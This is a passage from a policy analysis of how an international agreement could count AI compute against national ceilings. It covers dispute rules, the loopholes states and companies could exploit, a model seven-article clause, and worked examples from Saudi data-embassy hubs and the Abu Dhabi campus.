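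If the site counts against H, neither A nor B has a reason to settle quickly, because a settlement could only reduce the room under their ceilings. H wants a decision but has no say over a contract between two foreign companies. If H's ceiling were 130 instead of 150, counting the site would put H in breach because two other governments disagreed. H could threaten to cut off the power, but that is a drastic step against a paying customer, and an enclave agreement may rule it out.

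There is a simpler rule for a site that one government already counts. The site can stay in that government's total until both governments sign a transfer, as in the August sale. New START also put the burden on the government that wanted to remove something from its count. This rule can't be applied to a new site, which has no earlier entry.

The best rule for a new site is probably to keep the published totals separate from the ceilings. The secretariat would list the site once, on the line for unassigned clusters, and reserve 40 under both A's ceiling and B's. Without the reservation, the unassigned line would work like the rule in the table's first row, and both governments would benefit from disputing the site.

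### A deadline and a default

Even if both states reserve room under their ceilings for the cluster, A can still tie up B's room by prolonging the dispute, so the dispute needs a time limit. The outcome at the deadline matters at least as much as the date. Suppose A privately knows that the site should count against its own ceiling.

If an unsettled site passes to the host, A only has to wait until the deadline, when A and B each get their 40 back and the site counts against H instead. If the default is to split the site equally, A still benefits from waiting, because only 20 counts against it instead of 40. But if a panel applies the agreement's tests at the deadline, A can expect to be assigned the whole site, just as if it had conceded on the first day. Since the 40 is already reserved under its ceiling, A's only reasons to wait are to inconvenience B or to hope that the panel makes a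 mistake.

The fallback to the host after 180 days should therefore apply only when the panel finds that no other test identifies a state, or when the panel fails to decide in time. Otherwise A and B could stall together until the 180 days pass.

Most of the timetable could come from existing procedures. Ten days to answer a question, 15 to convene a meeting and four weeks to talk add up to 53 days. A panel with another 37 days would finish within 90, the interval between registers in the draft AI agreement. By stalling, A could then cost B's company at most about $170 million in rental income, which is still a lot of money.

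The procedure also has to work when one government doesn't take part. Each side could choose one panel member from a standing list, and the secretariat could choose the chair and fill the place of any state that hasn't chosen a member within a week. A state that doesn't answer the original question in time should lose by default. The earlier version of the AI draft has a similar rule for training runs, under which 30 days of silence from the international agency counts as approval. Scher and colleagues dropped it in the later version, which requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Treating silence as consent is much less dangerous for a bookkeeping entry, which the secretariat can reverse, than for a training run that could produce a forbidden model.

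The panel's decision should also take effect even if the losing side doesn't sign it. If the panel finds against A, the secretariat would release the 40 reserved under B's ceiling and move the site from the unassigned line to A's total. A could still ignore its ceiling, but that would be an ordinary violation, and B could use the 40 again.

Large states may refuse to let any panel bind them. They might accept one that decides only which total a site belongs in, can't impose penalties and must reopen the case if the ownership changes. If they refuse that too, reserving room for the site under both ceilings indefinitely would still be safer than counting it against neither. This could unfairly force B to leave 40,000 H100-equivalents unbuilt for years, but every existing chip would still count against some state's ceiling.

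## How states could exploit the gaps

A and B may disagree in good faith about who controls an operator. But a government can benefit when a cluster is counted as another state's, nearly always because this leaves it more room under a compute ceiling. It then has a reason to create such disagreements, or to arrange its companies' affairs so that the tests attribute the cluster to another state.

No compute ceilings exist, so how states would behave under them is conjecture. The evidence comes from export controls, tax, fishing, banking and arms control, where companies and governments have exploited similar gaps, often legally.

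| Strategy | Gain | Rule that allows it | Trace | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips abroad instead of owning them | Capacity that sits in another state's total | A count by place or operator only | Long contracts and large payments | Count big reservations against the customer's state |
| Host and operator state each assign the cluster to the other | Neither uses up any room | An undefined term such as "jurisdiction" | Two declarations that name each other | A default state, and no removal until the other state signs |
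| Move the operator's headquarters or sell a nominal stake | The home state sheds clusters its people still direct | A test based on registration or legal title | The same managers and customers as before | Look at votes and contracts, and disregard moves that leave the owners unchanged |
| Divide a site into units below the threshold | Chips that appear in no declaration | A threshold for each site | One buyer behind many small orders | Apply the threshold to everything one controller has in the host state |
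| Switch operators around the reporting date | A lower total on the day that counts | Checks on dates known in advance | Two opposite transfers a few days apart | Extra dates drawn at random |
| Build in a state outside the agreement | Chips beyond a territorial count | Members count only their own soil | Export records and company accounts | Count by operator, and restrict chip sales to non-members |
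| Claim chips before ceilings are set, then disown them | A high ceiling with little under it | One rule for the starting figure and another for later totals | Chips that leave a total soon after the ceiling is fixed | Lower the ceiling when the claimed chips leave |

### Renting instead of owning

Renting is the only strategy on the list with direct evidence from AI chips. American rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but for years those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several cases. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud company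 for $1.2 billion. Together, those chips have the arithmetic speed of about 34,000 H100s.

These deals were legal and fairly open, and many customers in the region have reserved capacity for five to seven years. There were no national totals to hide the chips from. If there had been, China's would not have included these chips, whether they were counted by operator or by territory.

US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* is meant to close this gap. American export law covers items that cross a border, and the bill would extend it to foreigners who use an item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. A 2024 version passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*),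 and it was still pending in the Senate on 17 November (Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*).

Its purpose may survive in another bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against Chinese firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. He also reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed in early December to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one.

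The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November, without waiting for Congress, that also covers remote access and took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the authority for the whole rule. The department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

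The rule does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). A Chinese company could therefore respond by renting from an American data centre. Tan thinks this is probably already happening on some scale. Under a compute agreement, those chips would count towards the American ceiling.

The ordered tests count a cluster against the customer's home state if the customer has reserved more than half of it for at least a year. That would cover a five-year contract for a whole building, but not contracts for 45% of each of three buildings. Nvidia's policy has a similar weakness. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A buyer with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies.

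A better test would add an absolute limit. If one customer group has reserved more than, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents across all the members' clusters, the reserved chips would get their own entries and count against the customer's state. Operators would have to know who ultimately owns their customers, which governments have started to demand. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires some applicants for chip export licences to list remote users with a parent company in China, Russia or one of six other countries or territories.

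Without such a duty, there is little evidence. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after American controls began, but a billing address doesn't show where a chip is, let alone who is using it.

### Chartered fishing boats

The paired entries for clusters closely resemble how the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas counts the catch of chartered boats. One member can charter a boat that flies another member's flag. The catch counts against the charterer's quota, and the flag state has to record it separately from the catch of its other boats. Both states notify the commission of the charter, and the boat can't fish the flag state's quota while it is chartered.

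A Pacific fishery shows how such a rule can fail. In August 2015 Hawaii's longline fleet reached the American limit of 3,502 tonnes of bigeye tuna in the western and central Pacific, and the government closed the fishery. It reopened in October, after the fleet made a deal with the Northern Mariana Islands, an American territory with no international bigeye limit of its own. Up to 1,000 tonnes of further catch then counted against the territory, in return for money for local fisheries projects. A conservation group sued, but a federal court upheld the arrangement.

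The attribution rule worked as written and nobody concealed any fish, but it assigned the catch to a place with no limit. A compute agreement that counts rented chips against the customer's state would have the same flaw if that state had no ceiling. An American company could find a partner in such a state to sign the reservation, then use the chips itself. The remedy is to look at who directs the work and not to count chips against a customer's state that has no national ceiling.

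### Two states that each name the other

Suppose a company from A runs a site of 40,000 H100-equivalents in H. H declares that the site is A's because of who runs it, and A declares that it is H's because of where it stands. If the agreement uses only the word "jurisdiction", as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, each state can defend its position from the text.

Two countries' tax systems have missed companies in the same way. Apple Operations International was incorporated in Ireland and managed from the United States. Ireland taxed companies managed in Ireland, and the United States taxed companies incorporated in the United States, so neither treated it as resident. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the company had received about $30 billion over four years and had not filed an income tax return anywhere for five years. Ireland has since changed its law so that companies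 incorporated there are resident by default.

In the McDonald's case, Luxembourg exempted income that it knew the United States might not tax. A Luxembourg subsidiary collected royalties from restaurants in Europe and assigned them to a branch in the United States. In March 2009 Luxembourg agreed not to tax the royalties if the company could prove that the United States did. The United States did not tax them, because the branch was not a taxable business under American law, and in September Luxembourg dropped the demand for proof. The European Commission concluded in 2018 that Luxembourg had not given McDonald's illegal aid, since the exemption was consistent with the tax treaty between the two countries. Luxembourg then changed its law so that it could ask for confirmation that the other country taxes the income.

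The OECD responded in 2015 with a pair of linked rules. If a company deducts a payment from its taxable profits but the recipient's country doesn't tax it, the payer's country should refuse the deduction. If the payer's country allows it anyway, the recipient's country should tax the payment. More than 130 countries went further in 2021 and agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large groups. If a subsidiary pays less, the parent company's country can collect the difference, and other countries can do so if the parent's country does not. In January 2026 the participating countries exempted groups with American parents from both charges, which shows that a backstop works only if the biggest states accept it.

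For compute, the equivalent of Luxembourg's proof is the other state's signature on the paired entry. Without that signature, the site would stay in H's total. Two states that wanted to leave a cluster uncounted would then have to keep it off both registers from the start, which is ordinary concealment and much easier to recognise as a violation.

### A new headquarters

An operator's home state can also remove a cluster from its count without the host state's help. The operator can move its legal seat to a state that is still below its compute ceiling, or its owners can sell a majority of the shares to a friendly investor there and keep control by contract. In either case, the same engineers keep running the chips for the same customers.

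For years, American companies made this kind of move for tax reasons. They merged with a smaller foreign company and took its nationality, while their managers stayed in the United States. Since 2004, American law has treated the merged company as American if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80% of it, unless it has substantial business in its new home country. A compute agreement could copy that test and add a waiting period, so that a move reduces the old state's compute total only after a year.

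The November rule on chips also follows ownership. National Law Review reports that data centres have to check whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, partly to stop companies escaping through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the chip seller is presumed to know of a violation unless it can resolve the doubt. The same presumption would be useful to a secretariat, which could rarely prove who owns or controls a shell company.

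Headquarters alone can be a poor guide to where a company's chips should be counted, even if the company hasn't moved. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, has faced unproven allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under a test based only on headquarters, Megaspeed's chips would count against Singapore whether or not the allegations are true.

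### Small sites and convenient dates

If an agreement required states to declare sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, a company that wanted 40,000 could build five halls of 8,000 in different towns, and none would have to be declared. The company would lose some efficiency if it trained one large model across all five, but very little if it used them to answer customers' questions.

The November rule covers this by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share work as a single system, including over digital connections. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether the government might count them together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers. This is normal legal advice, not evidence of evasion, but it shows how quickly a threshold starts to affect how companies arrange their sites. Under the November rule, a Chinese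 company could still rent 750 H100s at each of 20 unlinked data centres, 15,000 in total, although an older rule might apply if it became the main user of one of them.

For a national total, the agreement should add up all the compute that one controller runs in a host state, whether or not the sites are linked, and apply the threshold to the sum. Electricity contracts and chip orders would reveal most clusters divided among several sites, because a company that buys 40,000 chips usually orders them together.

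States could also exploit reporting dates. Suppose A is 40 thousand over its ceiling and B is well under its own. On 28 March, A's company sells a site to a company from B, so the register for 31 March shows A at its limit. A's company buys the site back on 3 April. If it repeats this every quarter, A is over its ceiling for about 340 days a year but within it on all four reporting dates.

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, did something like this with its debts. Near the end of each quarter, it swapped securities for cash and recorded the deals as sales, although it had agreed to buy the securities back within days. According to the bankruptcy court's examiner, this removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008.

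The trick is harder with clusters, because B's government has to sign for the site each time and H has to consent to a new operator. It would therefore probably happen only between allies willing to share the room under their limits. The secretariat could add two or three register dates a year, chosen at random and announced only after they have passed. It could also disregard any transfer that the parties reverse within 180 days.

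### Building outside the agreement

Before the tank treaty was signed in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. This broke no rule, but Western governments protested, and in June 1991 Moscow promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of them, about a quarter.

States could place chips in countries outside a compute agreement, much as the Soviet Union moved tanks east of the Urals, beyond the area covered by the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. This would work better for chips than for tanks because chips can be used remotely. Some countries would welcome the business. Brookings describes countries that compete for data centres with cheap energy, quick permits and large subsidies. Counting compute by operator would keep member states' companies within their ceilings wherever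 they build, but it would miss a non-member's company that runs chips in its own country and rents them to a member's laboratory. The test for large reservations would have to catch those rentals.

The other remedy is to penalize states that stay outside the agreement. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with states that had not joined, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. A compute agreement could similarly bar members from selling AI chips to non-members that refuse to declare them. The United States has made a similar threat on its own. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions. A ban on chip sales would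 be only as effective as the members' control of the chip supply, which Chinese chipmakers could weaken.

### Claiming chips first and disowning them later

All the other strategies reduce a state's total, but while negotiators are setting ceilings based on existing totals, a state wants its total to be as large as possible.

In the three-state example, H could insist during the talks that all compute on its soil counts as its own, giving it a starting figure of 450 thousand H100-equivalents. A and B could count by operator and claim 2,350 thousand and 850 thousand. Ceilings set at these figures would total 3,650 thousand, although only 3,300 thousand exist. Once the ceilings are in force, H could agree that foreign-run sites belong to their operators. Its counted total would fall to 100 thousand, and it could build another 350 thousand without breaking any rule.

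The first half of this strategy, claiming more in order to get a higher limit, has a documented precedent among refrigerant makers. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits refrigerants called HFCs, and China's limit depends partly on how much it made and used from 2020 to 2022. Chinese manufacturers expected their own quotas to depend on their output in those years, and Chinese business media reported that many kept producing at a loss to secure a larger share. There seems to be no comparable case of a state claiming goods to raise its limit and then disowning them, so the second half is conjecture.

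The agreement should use one rule for the starting figures and every later total, and the secretariat should check the starting lists for duplicate serial numbers. If a cluster moves to another state's total in the first few years, part of the ceiling could move with it. That would protect a state whose company buys a site in good faith, and H would gain nothing by disowning the 350.

### When cheating pays

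Whether a state has a reason to hide compute depends on three numbers. Hiding it pays if

value of the hidden compute > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose 40,000 hidden H100-equivalents are worth $200 million a year to a state after costs, or about 57 cents an hour each. All figures below are invented, and dollar amounts are in millions.

| What the agreement does | Value in a year | Chance of detection | Penalty | Chance × penalty | Does hiding pay? |
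|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gap open | 200 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Bans it but accepts the operator's word | 200 | 5% | 500 | 25 | Yes |
| Compares two declarations | 200 | 30% | 500 | 150 | Yes |
| Compares them and audits customer contracts | 200 | 45% | 500 | 225 | No |
| Compares them and raises the penalty | 200 | 30% | 700 | 210 | No |

The first row covers cases where a state acts openly and still benefits because it breaks no rule. The Chinese rentals abroad and Hawaii's tuna catch were both examples. Better inspections don't help in such cases unless the rule changes.

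Several weak checks can together be as effective as one strong one. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent of each other. If each layer independently had a 10% chance of exposing the hidden chips, the chance that at least one would expose them is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, and hiding them would not be worth the risk. But that calculation fails if one well-placed official can defeat several layers at once. The real chances are also unknown, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence unclear.

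Raising the penalty has limits too. Suppose a state caught hiding chips has its ceiling cut by a multiple of the number it hid, for as long as it hid them. With a 30% chance of detection, the multiple has to be above 3.3 to deter hiding, so a state that hid 40,000 chips would lose a little over 133,000 from its ceiling. With a 10% chance, the multiple has to be above 10, and the state would lose more than 400,000. That is nearly half of B's ceiling of 900,000, and B would probably leave the agreement rather than accept it. Because a state can leave, no penalty can be worse for it than leaving, so spending on detection is safer than relying on larger penalties. The penalty should also grow with the time the chips were hidden, because a single $500 million fine for hiding them for five years comes to only $100 million a year.

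The test works best for states that want chips for commercial reasons. If a government believes a secret model would give it a decisive military advantage, $200 million is far too low a value, and a fine is unlikely to deter it.

### The case for leaving some gaps open

Closing every gap makes an agreement harder to reach, because each clear rule shows some government exactly what it will lose. The United States might want a territorial count for ceilings and an operator count for its legal powers, while a host like H wants the reverse. Both could sign an agreement that left the question open, and officials could then settle cases quietly as they arose. Tan suggests that Washington may have left cloud rentals unregulated on purpose. The rentals let it see what Chinese companies are doing and keep American companies in the market, and the threat of closing the gap later gives it leverage that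 it can use only once.

The best precedent for deliberate ambiguity is probably the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, three of the claims overlapped, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them. Article IV left all these positions as they were, so signing neither strengthened nor weakened anyone's claim. The treaty, which has lasted for more than sixty years, also lets its main members inspect any station on the continent, so nobody has to settle who owns a place before visiting it.

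A compute agreement could borrow the Antarctic Treaty's approach to sovereignty. It could state that counting a cluster against the United States implies nothing about whose courts or police have authority there, which would probably make the counting rule easier to accept. But a compute ceiling requires a total, which the Antarctic Treaty does not. Leaving open which state a cluster counts against would give some state room to build, and that room would grow with the amount of contested compute. If contested compute grew as fast as the world's total, the 350 thousand H100-equivalents in the three-state example would be more than 1.1 million a year later.

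Ambiguity is also less risky in a government's own rules than in a treaty, because the government can reinterpret its rules alone. The Commerce Department now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which surprised lawyers who had read its earlier advice. A court may not accept that claim, but the department could announce an interpretation without anyone else's agreement. Treaty members would have to agree on one after those who benefited from the gap had already relied on it.

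## A model clause tested on six clusters

The seven articles below are an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed them. They assume that each member of the agreement has one ceiling, and they use options selected from those discussed in earlier sections.

### Seven articles

1. Scope and unit. This agreement covers all the AI chips that one operator, with its parent and subsidiaries, runs in one host state, if together they exceed 1,000 H100-equivalents. The operator is whoever decides who may use the chips. A chip's capacity is its maker's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, divided by 989 trillion calculations a second. A chip counts from the day the operator accepts it or first runs any work on it, until the secretariat certifies that it has left the site or no longer exists.

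2. One state for each chip. Every chip counts against the first state that these tests identify:
   - (a) the host state or the operator's home state, if the two have filed an agreement naming one of them;
   - (b) the home state of a customer that has reserved the chip for at least a year, if that customer's reservations exceed half of the cluster or 10,000 H100-equivalents worldwide;
   - (c) the operator's home state;
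   - (d) the host state.

A company's home state is the state of whoever can direct most of its votes, by shares or by contract. If nobody can, its home state is where it has its headquarters, unless holders from other states direct a quarter or more of the votes, in which case it has no home state. The law that applies inside an enclave does not affect a company's home state.

3. Two declarations. Every 90 days, the host state and the operator's home state each send the secretariat the serial numbers of the chips in every cluster. Both lists describe the same date, and each state compiles its own from separate records. Where no second member can declare, the secretariat uses the chipmaker's sales records instead.

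4. Paired entries. Every chip starts in its host state's total. It moves to another total only when both members have signed an entry with its serial number, and the entry takes effect from the date of the sale or other event behind it.

5. Disputes. A cluster that already counts against a member stays there while members disagree about it. A new cluster goes on a published line for unassigned chips, and the secretariat reserves room for it under each claimant's ceiling. A panel applies Article 2 within 90 days, and its decision needs no signature. After 180 days without a decision, the cluster counts against the host.

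6. States outside the agreement. Tests (a) to (c) skip any state that has not joined or has no ceiling. If a member's company runs chips in a state outside the agreement, or reserves them there on the terms of test (b), that member declares and counts them alone. Members sell no AI chips to a state outside the agreement unless it declares its clusters.

7. End of an enclave. The end of an enclave agreement does not by itself move any chip between totals. If the operator loses control of chips as a result, they count from that day against the state that has taken control, with or without its signature. A host can avoid this by letting the operator remove them.

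| Article | Reason | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Splitting a site into small halls gains nothing | A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, as in the draft treaty on superintelligence |
| 2 | The state that can give the operator or main customer orders answers for the chips | Territory alone, which needs only an address |
| 3 | Separate records expose mistakes that one list would hide | One declaration, plus inspections |
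| 4 | No total can fall until another rises | Each state corrects its own total and reviewers look for gaps |
| 5 | Neither claimant gains room by arguing | Count the cluster against the host until the panel decides |
| 6 | Chips on members' soil always count somewhere | Let only members own or operate AI chips |
| 7 | Whoever holds the chips can use them, whatever the law of the room | Move the chips on the day the agreement ends |

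Article 2 makes one change to the earlier list of tests, which moved a whole cluster once one customer had reserved more than half of it. Article 2 moves only the reserved chips, so a customer whose share rises from 49% to 51% doesn't also move the rest of the cluster.

The strictest alternative in the table comes from the treaty draft on If Anyone Builds It, which would deny states that haven't joined any AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. That rule suits a ban, but in an agreement to count compute it would exclude foreign companies even though the host can declare their chips.

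### Six clusters

Suppose that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, the United States, France, Germany and Japan have joined, that a state called N has not, and that nobody has yet filed an agreement or made a large reservation. The cluster sizes are invented, except for the hall of 13,155 H100-equivalents used throughout.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Who declares | Counts against | A later transfer |
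|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private hub in Saudi Arabia; the French government runs it | 8,000 | Saudi Arabia and France | France (c) | France hands it to Saudi Arabia: 8,000 move there |
| Extended hub in Saudi Arabia under French law; an American company runs it | 13,155 | Saudi Arabia and the US | US (c) | A Japanese company buys it: 13,155 move to Japan |
| Virtual hub; a Saudi company serves German, Japanese and Kenyan customers | 20,000 | Saudi Arabia, checked against sales records | Saudi Arabia (c) | A German bank reserves 11,000 for two years: those move to Germany |
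| An American cloud company's ordinary data centre in the Emirates | 30,000 | The Emirates and the US | US (c) | The company ships 5,000 home: the American total stays the same |
| Joint venture in the Emirates, half American and half Emirati | 40,000 | The Emirates, checked against sales records | The Emirates (d) | The American partner buys another 1%: 40,000 move to the US |
| A company from N runs a data centre in Saudi Arabia | 12,000 | Saudi Arabia, checked against sales records | Saudi Arabia (d) | N joins and accepts a ceiling: 12,000 move to N |

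The six clusters hold 123,155 H100-equivalents. The next table first counts every chip under its host, then applies the entries and shows the totals again after all six transfers.

| | On its soil | Moved out | Moved in | Total | Total after the transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 53,155 | 21,155 | 0 | 32,000 | 17,000 |
| The Emirates | 70,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 43,155 | 43,155 | 70,000 |
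| France | 0 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11,000 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13,155 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Sum | 123,155 | 51,155 | 51,155 | 123,155 | 123,155 |

Both totals match the actual number of chips. Without the clause, each member might count every chip it had some claim to. The hosts would count all 123,155, France would add both hubs under its law, the United States would add three clusters including the whole joint venture, and the states of the virtual hub's customers would add 20,000 between them. The declared total would be 247,465, about twice the real figure.

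The private hub is the easiest to assign, but it is among the hardest to check because Saudi officials can't normally go in. *KSA* (O'Connell 2025), a lawyer's summary of the Saudi draft, lists among the regulator's duties a register of all hubs with the corresponding foreign states and agreements. Saudi officials would therefore know that the hub exists, but they wouldn't have a list of its chips. If France hired an American contractor to run the machines, the chips would still count against France under test (b), because the French government has reserved the whole hall.

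The hall in the extended hub adds nothing to France's total even though French law governs it, so France might object. But *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Singh, 2025) describes the extended hub as the form for a guest state that can't run its own infrastructure, with an operator that may be local or foreign. A government that depends on an American company to keep the hall running is in a weak position to shut it down.

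According to Clyde & Co, a state whose law applies in a virtual hub needs only Saudi approval, so Germany, Japan and Kenya might have no officials involved with the hub. This is another reason not to ask them to declare it. The German bank's reservation would be discovered through the operator, which Singh reports would have to keep detailed records.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest real project for testing the articles is the five-gigawatt AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi. It is being built by G42, which is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser. Under the terms in the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), several American companies will help operate the campus, and only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers will get its compute.

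Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 will build and OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the Emirati president's website. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also lists Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as partners. Article 2 ignores partners that only supply equipment or money. Both operators are American, so the cluster would count against the United States unless foreign investors direct a quarter of either company's votes.

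The chips themselves are divided differently. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, reported that G42 would keep 20% of the 500,000 chips a year that the deal allows and American companies would get the rest. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, a year's imports would add 500,000 H100-equivalents on Emirati soil, of which 400,000 would count toward the American total and 100,000 toward the Emirati one.

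The Emirates' share could be smaller still if American cloud companies also use G42's chips, as Patel and colleagues expect. Microsoft is G42's biggest customer. If it reserved 60,000 of G42's 100,000 chips for a year, those would count toward the American total under test (b), leaving the Emirates with 40,000, or 8% of the chips on its soil. The two governments could choose another split by filing an agreement under test (a).

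G42 also runs data centres in the United States, including a 10-megawatt site in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in upstate New York. Under the same articles, those chips would count against the Emirates unless an American customer had reserved them. The United States might welcome the extra room under its ceiling, but it would have to accept that chips in New York counted towards the Emirati total.

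These figures describe a plan from May 2025, and it is harder to establish what has been delivered. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that in May 2026 the Emirati ambassador confirmed the first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips, but it does not give the number of chips. It lists the campus's first 500 megawatts as due to come online in 2026, while Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) gives 200 megawatts. Announced power capacity clearly cannot replace serial numbers as a way to count chips.

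Article 3 would matter here because it requires separate records. G42 is piloting a voluntary system that shows American officials, live, the American-designed chips it deploys in the Emirates and whether anyone is misusing them. But the Emirates would still need its own evidence for the second list, and the campus's electricity use would be a good place to start. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the finished campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

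The plan is also changing. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that, since Iran's attacks on the Gulf, Emirati officials have been considering a network of sites around the country instead of one campus, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Article 1 adds up all of an operator's sites in the country, so spreading them out wouldn't change any total, but visiting them would take longer.

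### When Saudi Arabia ends a hub

Lawyers disagree about whether the 120-day transition after Saudi Arabia ends a hub applies only to virtual hubs. Pinsent Masons reads the draft as giving every kind of hub 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allows. O'Connell writes that privileges would continue "in some cases". The final text may settle this, but a compute agreement shouldn't depend on it.

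According to Pinsent Masons, the period is meant to let customers move data and services to another provider. The lawyers' summaries don't cover moving the machines. A database can be copied out of Saudi Arabia in an afternoon, but 8,000 H100s have to be unplugged, packed, insured and flown out, and they can't be used until the new site has power.

Suppose Saudi Arabia ends its agreement with France on 1 March and both governments accept 120 days, until 29 June. The private hub holds 8,000 H100s. France ships 5,000 home by the deadline, then its staff lose their immunity and Saudi officials lock the hall with 3,000 chips inside. The registers would show:

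| | 31 March | 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| French total | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Saudi total, from this hub | 0 | 3,000 |
| Chips on Saudi soil, from this hub | 8,000 | 3,000 |

Saudi Arabia's total includes the 3,000 chips even if they are useless for a while without French passwords, because an engineer might eventually get them running. If Saudi Arabia objects to counting them, it can let France collect them.

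Ending the agreement with France would also remove the legal basis for the extended hub. The American company has its own agreement with the Saudi authority. If it were allowed to keep operating under ordinary Saudi law, its 13,155 H100-equivalents would stay in the American total. If it had to leave, Article 7 would apply to whatever it left behind.

O'Connell adds that Saudi Arabia could end approvals if it broke off relations with a designated foreign state. In the virtual hub, German customers might then lose the protection of German law while Japanese and Kenyan customers kept theirs. The chips would stay in the Saudi total throughout, except for any that a German customer had reserved under test (b).

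### Where the answer is still doubtful

The clause works worst for the joint venture, because a sale of 1% of the shares moves 40,000 H100-equivalents from one state's count to another's. A government near its limit could ask its company not to buy the shares, or ask the other partner to buy them. A casting vote for the chairman might have the same effect as the extra 1%, and lawyers could argue about whether it lets anyone "direct most of the votes". If the venture built in N, no state in the agreement would count its chips, because it has no home state and test (d) would assign them to a host outside the agreement. The clause needs another line for that case, probably one that assigns half of the chips to each partner's state.

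The operator can be just as hard to identify. Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has a $5 billion deal with Amazon for an "AI Zone" that will run AI services on Amazon's platforms. If Humain could cut the power and Amazon could block a customer's account, each would have some say over who uses the chips, but Article 1 assumes that one body decides this. Arab News (2026) reports that Humain's partnership with the American company xAI will also develop large-scale infrastructure, which could raise the same question. The two governments could settle either case under test (a) if they do so before the chips arrive.

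A harder objection is that Article 2 ignores the guest state's law. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reports Bloomberg's suggestion that the Saudi hub law could let the United States control computing power in "data embassies" to keep advanced military AI from China. Suppose Humain ran such a hub under American law and the United States could order it to drop a customer or shut down. The cluster would count against Saudi Arabia under test (c), even though the United States had much of the practical control. The articles could add a test for a guest state that can switch the chips off, but the secretariat would then have to read every enclave agreement, and many of those may be secret.

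Singh reports that Saudi officials could enter a hub during a fire, a flood or a cyberattack. A two-day stay surely wouldn't amount to taking control under Article 7, but a six-month stay might, and the article sets no time limit. A reasonable limit would be thirty days, after which the panel could decide whether the officials had taken control.

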